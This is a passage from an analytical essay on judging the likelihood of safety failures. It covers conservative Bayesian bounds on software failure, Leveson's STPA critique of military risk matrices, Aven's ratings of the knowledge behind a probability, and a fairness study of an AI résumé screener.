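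For example, an assessor might think it equally likely that the people who wrote the requirements were careful or careless. If they were careful, the probabilities are 0.0002 for A and 0.002 for B. If they were careless, the probabilities are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is (0.0000004 + 0.0000324)/2 = 0.0000164, which is 64% above the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages.

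Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume such a fault would make the system fail on every demand, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. The bound then becomes roughly 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

C supplies half of that total, and its share grows as the channels get better. If both channel figures improve to 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in 100 million, but the total stays near 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that C then limits what anyone can claim. They took its value from a British nuclear convention about how far to trust such claims, not from test data.

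Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to avoid using C. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. They call this multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. The result holds however closely the two beliefs are linked, but it doesn't limit how unreliable the system could be in the remaining 15% of cases.

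### The worst prior that fits a belief

The shape of the prior near zero distorted the 1979 core melt estimate, and software experts are no better able to specify a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only one or two beliefs. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. This resembles Walley's ranges, except that the analyst reports only the pessimistic end.

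Bishop and colleagues wanted to check some reasoning they had noticed at Sizewell B. People seemed reasonably confident that the software's failure probability was below 1 in 10,000, so they claimed only 1 in 1,000 and treated that as certain. Nobody said how confident they were or needed to be. This is a good case for the hidden-judgment reply because the confidence needed is very high. The expert has not said how bad the software could be if its failure probability is not below 1 in 10,000, so in that case it could always fail. To guarantee an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,000 before any testing, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

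Testing makes the bound much more useful. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a program is perfect and says nothing about how bad it might be otherwise. The program then handles 1,000 demands, chosen to represent real operation, without a failure. The worst prior puts the whole 10% of doubt on a single failure probability, z. Bayes' rule gives an expected failure probability on the next demand of

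0.1 × z × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰)

The term (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰ is the chance that a program with failure probability z passes all the tests. If z were 0.01, the program would almost certainly have failed at least one test, so that value is very unlikely given that it passed them all. If z were one in a million, the program would almost certainly pass, but it would fail too rarely to matter much. The worst value lies in between, at about 0.00104. A program with that failure probability passes all the tests 35% of the time, and the formula gives 0.000039, or about 1 in 25,000.

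The same calculation for weaker beliefs in perfection gives these results. The last column uses the worst prior as well.

| Belief in perfection before testing | Bound before testing | Bound after 1,000 clean demands | Belief in perfection after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.000039 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.00028 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 48% |

Dropping from 90% to 50% confidence in perfection makes the bound seven times worse. More testing leaves that ratio roughly unchanged, because both bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demands completed without failure. The two reactor analysts with different gamma priors, by contrast, would eventually have converged. An expert can improve the bound by stating a further belief. Bishop and colleagues give a bound of 0.000186 for someone who is 50% confident of perfection and also 90% confident that the failure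 probability is no higher than 0.0005.

This result depends heavily on the expert's belief that the program might be perfect. An expert who is 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, but won't say that the program might be perfect, gets a bound of 0.00054 after 1,000 demands without a failure. No amount of further testing brings it below 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple program may be completely right than saying that a complicated one has faults but very rarely fails. That seems plausible, but experts can be comfortable with a judgment that is poorly calibrated. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that they had little idea what values assessors would give in practice, because nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection.

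The bound is also the worst case only for the question the analyst asked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a different question, the chance of getting through a given number of future demands. For the 90% expert and 1,000 more demands, that prior places the expert's doubt at a failure probability of about 0.00072, and the chance of at least one failure is at most 2.6%. Applying the earlier bound of 0.000039 to each of those demands separately would give 3.9%, which errs on the safe side but is about 50% higher.

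These calculations assume that demands are independent of one another. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. If a fault causes failures only in very cold weather, a thousand failure-free demands in summer are much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand spread over several years.

### Failure rates too low to test

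Testing can support a claim that software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands on average. By the usual statistical calculation, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in that claim. Testing is impractical for the requirement that Butler and Finelli considered for aircraft flight controls, which allows no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

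Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut: extrapolating the decline in failure probability as programmers find and remove faults. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fault was removed to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

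Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the same requirement in 16 days. They warned that slow systems usually take much longer to test than that. Still, reactor protection is much closer to this exception than flight control is, and the Sizewell target was far less strict.

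Littlewood does not dispute any of this, and in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Even starting from 90% confidence that the software is perfect, the expert would need about 39 million failure-free demands to bring the worst-case bound down to one in a billion.

Researchers in his group disagree about how much the record of airliners can add. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the good history of highly assured aircraft software supports very low probabilities of imperfection. Lorenzo Strigini, also at City, is more doubtful. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he says the analyses that support claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong". He asks his audience to imagine that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability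 of 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. The risk on a flight in a new model is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad models. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a tiny claimed probability means little without a statement of how likely the claim is to be true.

The same methods are now being considered for vehicles that depend on machine learning. Salako and Muhammad name the protection functions of autonomous vehicles as one use for conservative Bayesian inference. A belief in perfection is plausible for a small program that brakes when an obstacle is too close, but hard to defend for a neural network that has to recognize pedestrians in any weather. An assessor could treat the network as channel A and the braking program as channel B. The braking program would still depend on its sensors and on someone having chosen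 the right moment to brake.

### Perfect against the wrong requirement

Leveson's strongest rejoinder is that most software accidents come from flawed requirements, which careful programming won't fix. Littlewood and Rushby largely agree that requirements are a major source of the problem. They therefore define perfection against the critical safety properties of the whole system instead of the detailed requirements, which they say are "often wrong".

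That definition helps only if someone has identified the right safety properties. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as its designers required, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong idea to apply when choosing what to monitor, since such a rule works better in some situations than in others.

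An assessor can include a degree of belief about the requirements in the calculation, and the two-channel argument already does this as part of C. If there is a 1% chance that a requirement is missing, and its absence would matter on 1 demand in 1,000, this possibility adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, which equals the whole suggested value of C. If the chance is 20%, it adds 0.0002, ten times the bound of 1 in 50,000. For complicated software, 20% doesn't seem especially pessimistic, so the suggested value of C is hard to defend outside very simple systems.

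Ordinary testing may not reduce that 20%. The calculations assume that the tester can always tell a safe response from an unsafe one. A tester checking the Mars Polar Lander's software against its requirements would see the engines shut off at the touchdown signal and mark the test as passed.

An independent search for missing requirements, for example with STPA, is better evidence. Suppose a review has a 70% chance of finding a missing requirement if there is one. If it finds nothing, the 20% probability that one is missing falls to 0.2 × 0.3/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. Three clean reviews would bring it below 1% if the reviewers missed things independently, which probably wouldn't be true if they learned about the system from the same documents. If a review does find a missing requirement, the engineers should add it, as Leveson says, but the assessor should also consider what else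 the original authors forgot.

The record of past safety claims is another source of evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose studying how often such claims have proved wrong, and how badly. They include wrong assumptions and omitted hazards as well as faulty code, and mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that a failure probability is below one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The expected probability can then be as high as 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed limit. Lowering that limit to one in a trillion, at the same confidence, would barely change the result.

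Strigini's group plans to report on Airworthiness Directives, which regulators issue to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service. This record could give assessors a starting figure for the chance that a claim is wrong. They would still have to judge how far the history of airliners applies to a driverless car, since the requirement that their probabilities be coherent doesn't determine the answer.

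Strigini also recommends a backup claim, meaning a weaker limit that would still hold if the main claim were wrong. In his airliner example, a reliable backup limit of 1 in 10,000 for the bad models would cut the overall risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. But the backup must not depend on the same mistaken assumption as the main claim. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps, but the aircraft's health test had rated it the better of the two fuel computers. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise its own alarm, but the warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and the same faulty test classed at least one as working.

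## The Black Hawk risk matrix: likelihood judgments without numbers

Many safety assessments contain no calculated probabilities. The US Department of Defense requires program managers to use a risk matrix, a grid on which they place each danger by how severe and how likely it is. Both ratings are usually words. This is the version in the military's system safety standard:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
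|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If an event would be catastrophic, its risk is medium when analysts call it "improbable" but high when they call it "occasional".

Leveson thinks such ratings mislead for much the same reasons that calculated probabilities do. In her 2019 paper, she compared the official ratings of two military systems with the results of STPA, then proposed another way to rate likelihood. Neither her ratings nor the official ones contain probabilities, so the paper is a good test of the hidden-judgment reply, which predicts that she still judges likelihood.

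### What the helicopter assessment called improbable

In 2012 the manufacturer Sikorsky assessed an upgraded version of the Army's Black Hawk helicopter. One hazard it listed was "loss of displayed flight state information", in which the pilots lose the instrument readings that tell them what the helicopter is doing. Its official rating was catastrophic but improbable, which makes it a medium risk. The only protections the assessment considered were backup hardware and rigorous software development.

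Leveson objects that backups can share a design error and that rigorous development doesn't correct wrong requirements. She also criticizes the common assumption that the crew will notice a problem and respond correctly.

Her team's STPA looked for ways the crew could respond wrongly. A helicopter's main rotor tends to spin the fuselage in the opposite direction, and the pilots use pedals to counter this. One unsafe control action was that the crew does not press the pedals far enough and hits the ground or an obstacle. Among the possible reasons were these:

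- The instruments malfunction and mislead the crew in poor visibility.
- The instruments work as intended but do not show the crew enough to choose the right pedal input.
- The crew is confused about which mode the automation is in, and so about how the helicopter will respond.

According to Leveson, the team found "realistic and relatively likely" scenarios leading to every failure that the official Black Hawk risk assessment had dismissed as improbable. She adds that the assessment rated the loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, even though lost communication had contributed to a 1994 accident in which American F-15s shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq.

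These are good reasons to distrust the official ratings, but they don't show what the ratings should have been. A scenario shows that something can happen but not how often, and a single accident means little without the number of flights. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal. Her own team collected it by applying her method to systems that others had already assessed, and she doesn't say how many scenarios there were or how the team judged that some were relatively likely.

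### The support vessel and the submarine

The second system was a new naval vessel with software that controls its position. Leveson writes that the vessel went into service based on the official assessment, while the STPA results were ignored. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage.

Her student Blake Abrecht did the STPA in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel Dynamic Positioning* (2016). He studied Navy support vessels that escort another ship at close range while a computer steers them. An independent team had already built a fault tree for a collision. The team put the chance that a misdirected vessel would turn toward a given object at 0.5, and the chance that the operator would then fail to prevent a collision at 0.015.

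Abrecht described how the operator could do much worse without any equipment failing. The crew sets the alarm thresholds by hand and should change them as the distance between the ships changes. A busy crew might forget, and the alarm would then come too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew forgets on one escort in ten and that the operator then fails half the time. The overall chance of failing becomes 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0635, more than four times the original 0.015. Abrecht proposed having the system adjust the thresholds itself.

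He also found a weakness in a test. Testers had disabled each of the vessel's three signal processing units in turn, and the vessel held its position each time, but it was almost stationary during the test. Each unit controls its own thruster, engine and rudder, so losing one in the middle of an escort maneuver could leave the vessel unable to keep clear of the other ship.

Leveson does not identify the collision, but it was probably the one in the U.S. Navy's *USS Louisiana Collision at Sea* (2016). On August 18, 2016, three months after Abrecht finished his thesis, a Navy support vessel and the ballistic-missile submarine *Louisiana* collided off Washington state. Nobody was hurt, and both ships returned to port under their own power. Navy Times' *Submarine Louisiana collision under investigation* (2016) names the support vessel as the *Eagleview* and describes impact damage to both hulls.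 The Navy was still investigating when the article was published.

Leveson writes only that the accident "sounds like" a scenario from the STPA, which is weak evidence for the method. Abrecht lists at least 46 scenarios, so a later collision might well resemble one of them whatever its cause. The fault tree was also about collisions. The evidence would be much stronger if an investigation had found that one of Abrecht's proposed requirements would have prevented the accident.

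### Rating the controls

Leveson would keep the matrix but change what analysts put in it. They would rate hazards, such as an aircraft flying too close to the ground, instead of component failures. For likelihood, they would use the strength of the potential controls on each cause, from strongest to weakest:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. Designers can reduce or control its occurrence.
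3. The system or its operators can detect it and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

Engineers can make such a rating before they have a detailed design or any failure data. The rating also directs their attention to things they can change.

Gregorian and Yoo (2021), two of Leveson's master's students, developed the idea into a scoring system in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*. They call the effectiveness of controls a "proxy for probability". A design change that reduces a cause scores 3, detection with a response scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. The analyst adds the scores but counts each kind of control only once. To comply with the military standard, they match each total to a likelihood word: 0 is frequent, 1 is probable, 2 or 3 is occasional, 4 or 5 is remote, and 6 is improbable.

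In one of their examples, the pilot of a planned helicopter misunderstands what the flight controls are doing and loses control. They propose an alerting system, an emergency response system and better training, which score 2, 2 and 1. The first two are the same kind of control, so only one of them counts, and the total is 2 + 1 = 3, or "occasional". They then judge how severe the outcome would be with each protection alone, on a scale from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible. These scores are 4, 3 and 2, which average 3, or "marginal". In the standard matrix, an occasional and marginal event is a medium risk.

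The averaging can perversely raise the risk rating when safeguards are added. With the alerting system alone, the control score would be 2, which is still "occasional", and the severity score would be 4, or "negligible", so the risk would be rated low. Adding an emergency system and better training raises the rating to medium, though neither makes the helicopter more dangerous. Using the best severity score instead of the average would remove this particular defect.

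A more basic problem is that the scores only rank the controls. Detection plus training totals 3, as does a design change, but nothing in the method shows that they protect equally well. Leveson makes a similar criticism of the standard matrix, whose ordinal scales rule out sophisticated calculations.

The score also doesn't reflect how often a danger arises. A cause with no protection against it scores 0 and counts as "frequent", whether it would occur on every flight or once in a century. That is a reasonable precaution while engineers can still change the design cheaply, but it does little to help them decide which cause to work on first.

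### The likelihoods behind the words

Apostolakis had made the central point of the hidden-judgment reply in 2003, when he was answering PRA's public critics rather than Leveson. He wrote that traditional safety analyses also deal with probabilities but leave them unquantified. Engineers who find that a component's failure would be unacceptable add a backup or a safety margin to make failure less likely, without knowing by how much. When the plant meets all such requirements, people conclude that there is no "undue risk", though nobody has quantified that risk either.

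Leveson's paper fits this description. She calls some scenarios relatively likely and assumes, as she acknowledges, that stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She also expects more comprehensive scenarios to produce better likelihood estimates. Abrecht writes that STPA is designed not to assign probabilities, yet argues that wrong alarm thresholds would give the operator a "much higher probability" of failing than in the fault tree.

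Some of her complaints about the matrix are really complaints about replacing numbers with categories. She objects that events with quantitatively different risks can get the same rating, and that changing the size of the categories can change the ranking. She also cites a finding by the risk analyst Anthony Cox that a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions when the more frequent events are the less severe ones. For example, take a simple matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 million:

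- An event with a 65% chance of losing $10 million has high likelihood and low severity, so it counts as a medium risk. The expected loss is $6.5 million.
- An event with a 40% chance of losing $40 million is low on both scales, so it counts as a low risk. The expected loss is $16 million.

The matrix puts these two in the wrong order, and anyone with the original figures could see that.

The hidden-judgment reply is right that judgments are harder to check when they are stated without numbers. In the Black Hawk dispute, the official analysts wrote "improbable" and Leveson's team wrote "relatively likely", so a reader can't tell whether they disagreed by a factor of ten or a factor of a million. Easterling could find the faulty assumption in the 1979 core melt estimate because the engineers had stated it in numbers.

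Leveson answers that the alternative is "making up probabilities." But if the analysts know that little, their verbal judgments are no better founded than numbers would be. Leveson has also used numbers herself. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, her group rated how severe each danger was and how well designers could mitigate it, then used weighted averages of the ratings to rank hundreds of possible designs. Such scores are hard to check against experience because nobody can test them for calibration, as they could a set of probabilities.

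### What a refused repair implies

A decision can also reveal something about a judgment of likelihood. Suppose a manager declines to spend $1 million on a fix that would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss. If the chance of the loss is p, the expected saving is

0.5 × p × $1 billion = $500 million × p

The expected loss without the fix is less than the fix's $1 million cost only if p is below 0.2%. A manager who wants to minimize expected cost and still refuses the fix must therefore believe that p is that low. If the engineers think it is closer to 2%, they can ask the manager to explain the difference, even if the manager never stated a probability.

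The choice puts only an upper bound on the believed probability, so 0.19% and one in a billion would both fit. The bound also depends on the decision rule and on who pays. A contractor who would bear only $100 million of the loss could refuse the fix at any probability up to 2%. Other managers may refuse it because they have no money left or doubt that it would work.

Some may never have considered the question, in which case 0.2% is the belief that would justify their decision, not one they held. Gregorian and Yoo conducted 23 interviews with people involved in military risk management and heard that much of the work was a "check in the box", including briefings meant to "make the boss happy". Requiring numbers would not fix that, since people can fill in a probability as carelessly as a word.

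Analysts can also make some choices without probabilities. If rewiring a misleading indicator lamp costs the same as warning operators about it, and the new wiring creates no new danger, rewiring is at least as good however likely the fault is. Leveson's ranking of controls works well in such cases. In *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines*, Puisa et al. (2019) also avoid probabilities, ranking safety requirements for wind farm service vessels by how many hazardous scenarios each one protects against. But this count gives every scenario equal weight, so an analyst who splits one scenario into three triples its influence.

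Judging likelihood is much harder to avoid when different hazards compete for the same money. Suppose a budget can pay either to eliminate a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, or to install a warning that halves a 1 in 100 chance of an equally bad one. Eliminating the first hazard lowers the chance of disaster by 0.0001, while the warning lowers it by 0.005, fifty times as much. Ranking the options only by strength of control would favor elimination, so recognizing that the warning is the better purchase requires at least a rough judgment that the second hazard is far more likely.

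### What readers make of words and numbers

People can agree on a phrase but mean different likelihoods by it. In 1951 the CIA's estimates office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official there, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Gregorian and Yoo's interviews point to the same problem in military programs, where a contractor and a program office may define "low probability" differently and so prioritize the same risk differently.

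David Budescu and colleagues tested readers more systematically in an experiment published in 2014. They showed people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. Participants' estimates of the intended probabilities were generally closer to 50% than the panel had meant, but they came closer to the panel's meaning when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the words. This is good evidence for adding numbers to words, although the participants were members of the public rather than engineers who use a risk matrix at work.

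Numbers can mislead readers too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. If an obviously random number can sway estimates, a probability in an official fault tree probably can as well.

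The figure of 0.015 for the ship's operator also looks more precise than it is. The fault tree's analysts started from a standard human error rate and adjusted it for the operator's experience and stress. Abrecht thought the standard rate meant very little outside a laboratory. The analysts could instead have written "probably between 1% and 10%, if the crew has set the alarm thresholds correctly". That wording would have been less likely to suggest false precision, and the Navy would have known which assumption to check.

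## Risk scientists' review of STAMP and their rating of the knowledge behind a probability

Terje Aven, a risk theorist and professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, wants analysts to report a probability together with the assumptions behind it and a rating of how good the evidence is. The probability and its assumption might read "between 1% and 10%, if the crew has set the alarm thresholds correctly." Aven accepts the Bayesian view that a probability is someone's judgment, but he also thinks, as Leveson does, that a probability can leave out much of the danger.

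### Two direct replies to Leveson

In *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) reviewed how well STAMP (with its hazard analysis, STPA) and FRAM deal with uncertainty and surprise. FRAM traces how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Other researchers had argued that both methods suit complex systems of people and technology. Bjerga, Aven and Zio concluded that the methods may reduce surprises, because they help analysts understand the system and its risks, but that people making decisions about risk also need other methods.

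This concedes a good deal to Leveson, since she designed STPA to find surprises such as the misleading lamp at the pressure tank. In a University of Stavanger podcast, Aven gave a practical reason for supplementing STPA, which is that nobody can spend enormous resources on every scenario, so analysts should express the risk of each as far as they can. Leveson's proposal to rate the controls on each hazard also supplements STPA, so the two sides mainly disagree about what to add.

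Aven's second reply concerns a dispute between Leveson and Erik Hollnagel, the safety researcher who developed FRAM. Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for preventing things from going wrong, and recommends adding "Safety-II", which concentrates on how things go right. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) called his Safety-I a straw man. She wrote that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. She used "Safety-III" for her own systems approach, which she later proposed for hospitals in *Safety-III* (2026).

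In this argument, Leveson defended risk assessment against the charge that its practitioners think they have foreseen and prevented everything. If they thought so, she wrote, they would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it. Her complaint about completeness is therefore compatible with thinking that analysts know their lists have gaps.

Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, objected that the literature on all three approaches said little about risk. He argued that the concepts and methods of risk analysis help people understand, choose between and apply the approaches. In the podcast, he agreed with Leveson on the main issue, that safety work must focus on what can go wrong. She had made the point by asking whether passengers' enjoyment of a flight matters more than preventing a crash.

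He added that a definition of safety must cover how severe bad events would be and how uncertain people are about them, as well as their absence. He did not name Leveson here, but *Engineering a Safer World* defines safety as freedom from accidents, so the point applies to her. Two plants may both have gone ten years without an accident while the second is much closer to having one. Leveson could easily accept this, since her account of organizational drift describes plants like the second.

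### What a probability leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick made probability part of their definition of risk. Flage and colleagues, who include Aven and Zio, instead define risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, and treat probability as one tool for describing that uncertainty. They write a probability as P(A | K), the probability of an event A given the analyst's background knowledge K, which includes data, models and assumptions. Two analysts can arrive at the same probability from very different knowledge, and someone who sees only the number can't tell what knowledge it is based on.

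In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009), Flage and Aven describe an analyst who has to estimate the chance that a gas leak on an offshore platform ignites but has only a crude model of how the gas spreads. The resulting probability expresses the analyst's judgment given that model, so Flage and Aven don't call it uncertain. The spread of the gas is uncertain, and they want the analyst to report that next to the probability. They also want a warning when the analyst has used an average for the number of people nearby. An average of two could mean that two people are always there or that twenty are there a tenth of the time, and a single leak could kill many more people in the second case.

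The risk scientists proposed criteria for rating the evidence behind a probability. The original version used a scale of uncertainty from minor to significant, and later versions use a scale of knowledge from strong to weak.

| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Disagree |
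| Understanding | Good, with models that predict accurately enough | Poor, with no models or ones that predict badly |

The analyst rates knowledge as strong only if all four conditions in the first column hold, weak if any condition in the second holds, and medium otherwise. The analyst also checks how sensitive the conclusion is to each doubtful input. The doubt matters little if only an unrealistically large change in the input would alter the conclusion.

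Flage and colleagues describe a more detailed check, which they call assumption deviation risk. Suppose a plant's risk assessment assumes that leaking gas ignites immediately. The analyst considers what would happen if it ignited after 30 seconds, how likely such a delay is, and how well the evidence supports the assumption. An assumption is critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and a deviation from it would raise the risk significantly.

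For example, an analyst might expect 0.5 deaths from immediate ignition and 6 from delayed ignition, because more gas would have built up by then. If delayed ignition has a 10% chance, the expected number is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05, more than twice the figure for immediate ignition alone. Flage and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for critical assumptions where possible. It is ordinary Bayesian practice, so they disagree with the Bayesians only about the doubts that remain after it. They think some doubts always remain, such as those about the data or current understanding of the physics.

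This check is especially useful when someone wants to relax a safety rule. *Contributions to risk management*, a University of Stavanger thesis, applies it to abandoned offshore wells. Analysts had calculated the leakage risk to justify cheaper sealing methods than the rules prescribe.

### Two hazards at 1%

Suppose analysts put two hazards at the same probability, 1% per trial. For the first, they have a record of 10 failures in 1,000 trials. For the second, they have only an expert's opinion, which they treat as worth 10 trials, or 0.1 failures in 10. Each hazard then goes through ten new trials, with one failure. Adding the new results to the old gives:

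- 11/1,010, or about 1.1%, for the first hazard
- 1.1/20, or 5.5%, for the second

A Bayesian can fairly say that the priors already reflected the difference in knowledge. Both had a mean of 1%, but the first was concentrated near it and the second was much wider. Flage and colleagues discuss a similar idea from Dennis Lindley, who suggested writing a well-supported probability of one half as 100/200 and a poorly supported one as 1/2.

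For this purpose, the two numbers are more useful than a verbal rating. A manager could learn from a rating of "weak knowledge" that the second estimate could change a lot, but would need the prior to calculate how much. The prior also shows where testing is worthwhile. If a repair makes sense only when the estimate is above 3%, one failure in ten tests would justify it for the second hazard, but no result from ten tests could justify it for the first.

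But that last result is also a problem for the Bayesian. If the first hazard failed in all ten new trials, the formula would give 20/1,010, or just under 2%. Any sensible engineer would reject that figure and conclude that something about the system had changed, so the 1,000 old trials no longer applied. The formula can't account for such a change because it assumes the old trials are still relevant. This supports Aven's view that the spread of a prior cannot express doubt about the assumptions behind it.

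The Bayesian can repair the model by including the doubt about whether the old record still applies. Suppose the analyst sees a 10% chance that it doesn't, in which case the failure probability would be 20%. The estimate before the new trials becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. After one failure in ten trials, the chance that the record no longer applies rises to about a quarter, and the estimate rises to nearly 6%, slightly higher than the estimate for the hazard backed only by weak opinion. A modest doubt about relevance can cancel most of the benefit of 1,000 trials.

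The repair works only for a doubt the analyst has thought of and can describe well enough to say what would happen if it were true. Aven says in the podcast that surprises from wrong assumptions cannot be quantified. The calculation shows that this is too strong for assumptions someone has listed, but it is much more plausible for assumptions nobody has noticed.

### A threshold for unfair hiring

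In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Aven's ideas to AI tools that screen job applicants. They were writing for researchers who measure the fairness of such tools and were not responding to Leveson. Of the 28 published sets of results they examined, 21 gave only single values, with no indication of how much those might vary.

In a case study, they reanalyzed how a language model called GritLM ranked equally qualified résumés with names that suggested white or Black men. They imagined an employer picking the top 50 candidates, then divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55.4% of the screenings. Resampling the data repeatedly gave a 95% interval of 54.1% to 56.7%, which makes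 the result look very secure.

They then changed the threshold to 0.666, the ratio for a split of 20 candidates to 30, which is the smallest gap among 50 candidates that is statistically significant. The share of discriminatory screenings fell to 20.7%, with an interval of 19.7% to 21.8%. Changing this one assumption moved the result by about 35 percentage points, although both intervals were less than three points wide. A statistical margin of error therefore shouldn't replace an account of the assumptions.

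Wilson and colleagues suggest combining the results into a single statement that the chance of harm lies between 19.67% and 56.70%. That is less convincing, because the two thresholds define harm differently. One figure estimates how often the model breaks a legal rule of thumb, and the other estimates how often the gap is too large to attribute to chance. An employer could need both figures, but they are clearer when reported separately. Collecting more résumés would not show which definition is right. Flage and colleagues mention the view that analysts must settle what a statement means before they discuss how uncertain it is, which applies here.

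### One strong rating in 81

Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, objected that the original categories for rating knowledge overlapped. They later gave the example of a hazard for which the assumptions are reasonable and experts broadly agree, but there are no data and the models are poor. One analyst could rate the knowledge as weak because two of the weak conditions hold, while another could rate it as medium because the evidence is mixed.

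Read literally, the rule supports the first analyst, but its wording had already confused people who knew it well. In a 2012 paper that Aven co-wrote, one strong condition was enough for the best rating and one weak condition was enough for the worst, so this hazard would have received both. Goerlandt had to apologize for misstating the rule in one of his papers.

Flage and Aven responded in 2017 with a clearer version, in which the analyst rates each of the four kinds of evidence as strong, medium or weak, and the lowest of the four becomes the overall rating. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, agreed that every combination of ratings now had exactly one overall rating, but they disliked some of the results and still thought analysts would interpret phrases such as "much reliable data" differently.

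Of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, only one is strong overall, 15 are medium and 65 are weak. (Goerlandt and Reniers count 16 medium and 64 weak, but only 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations have no weak rating and at least one medium one.) The combinations aren't equally common in practice, so this count doesn't show that analysts would rarely give a strong rating. Still, few analysts assessing rare disasters could claim plentiful data and accurate models.

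Their objection about extra evidence is stronger. Suppose one analyst has good data, agreement among experts and reasonable assumptions, and uses no model. Aven had said the criteria apply only where relevant, so this analyst's knowledge counts as strong. A second analyst has the same evidence and adds a crude model as a check. The overall rating drops to weak, so the second analyst could improve it by discarding the model. The military scoring system by Leveson's students had a similar defect, since adding safeguards could make a helicopter's risk rating worse.

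The ratings can also distort decisions. Some of Aven's work allows analysts to raise a risk by one category, from low to medium or from medium to high, if the knowledge behind it is medium or weak. If they always do so, five of the nine combinations of risk and knowledge are rated high and only one is rated low. A medium risk with weak evidence then gets the same rating as a high risk with strong evidence, although the first might call for more research and the second for immediate repairs.

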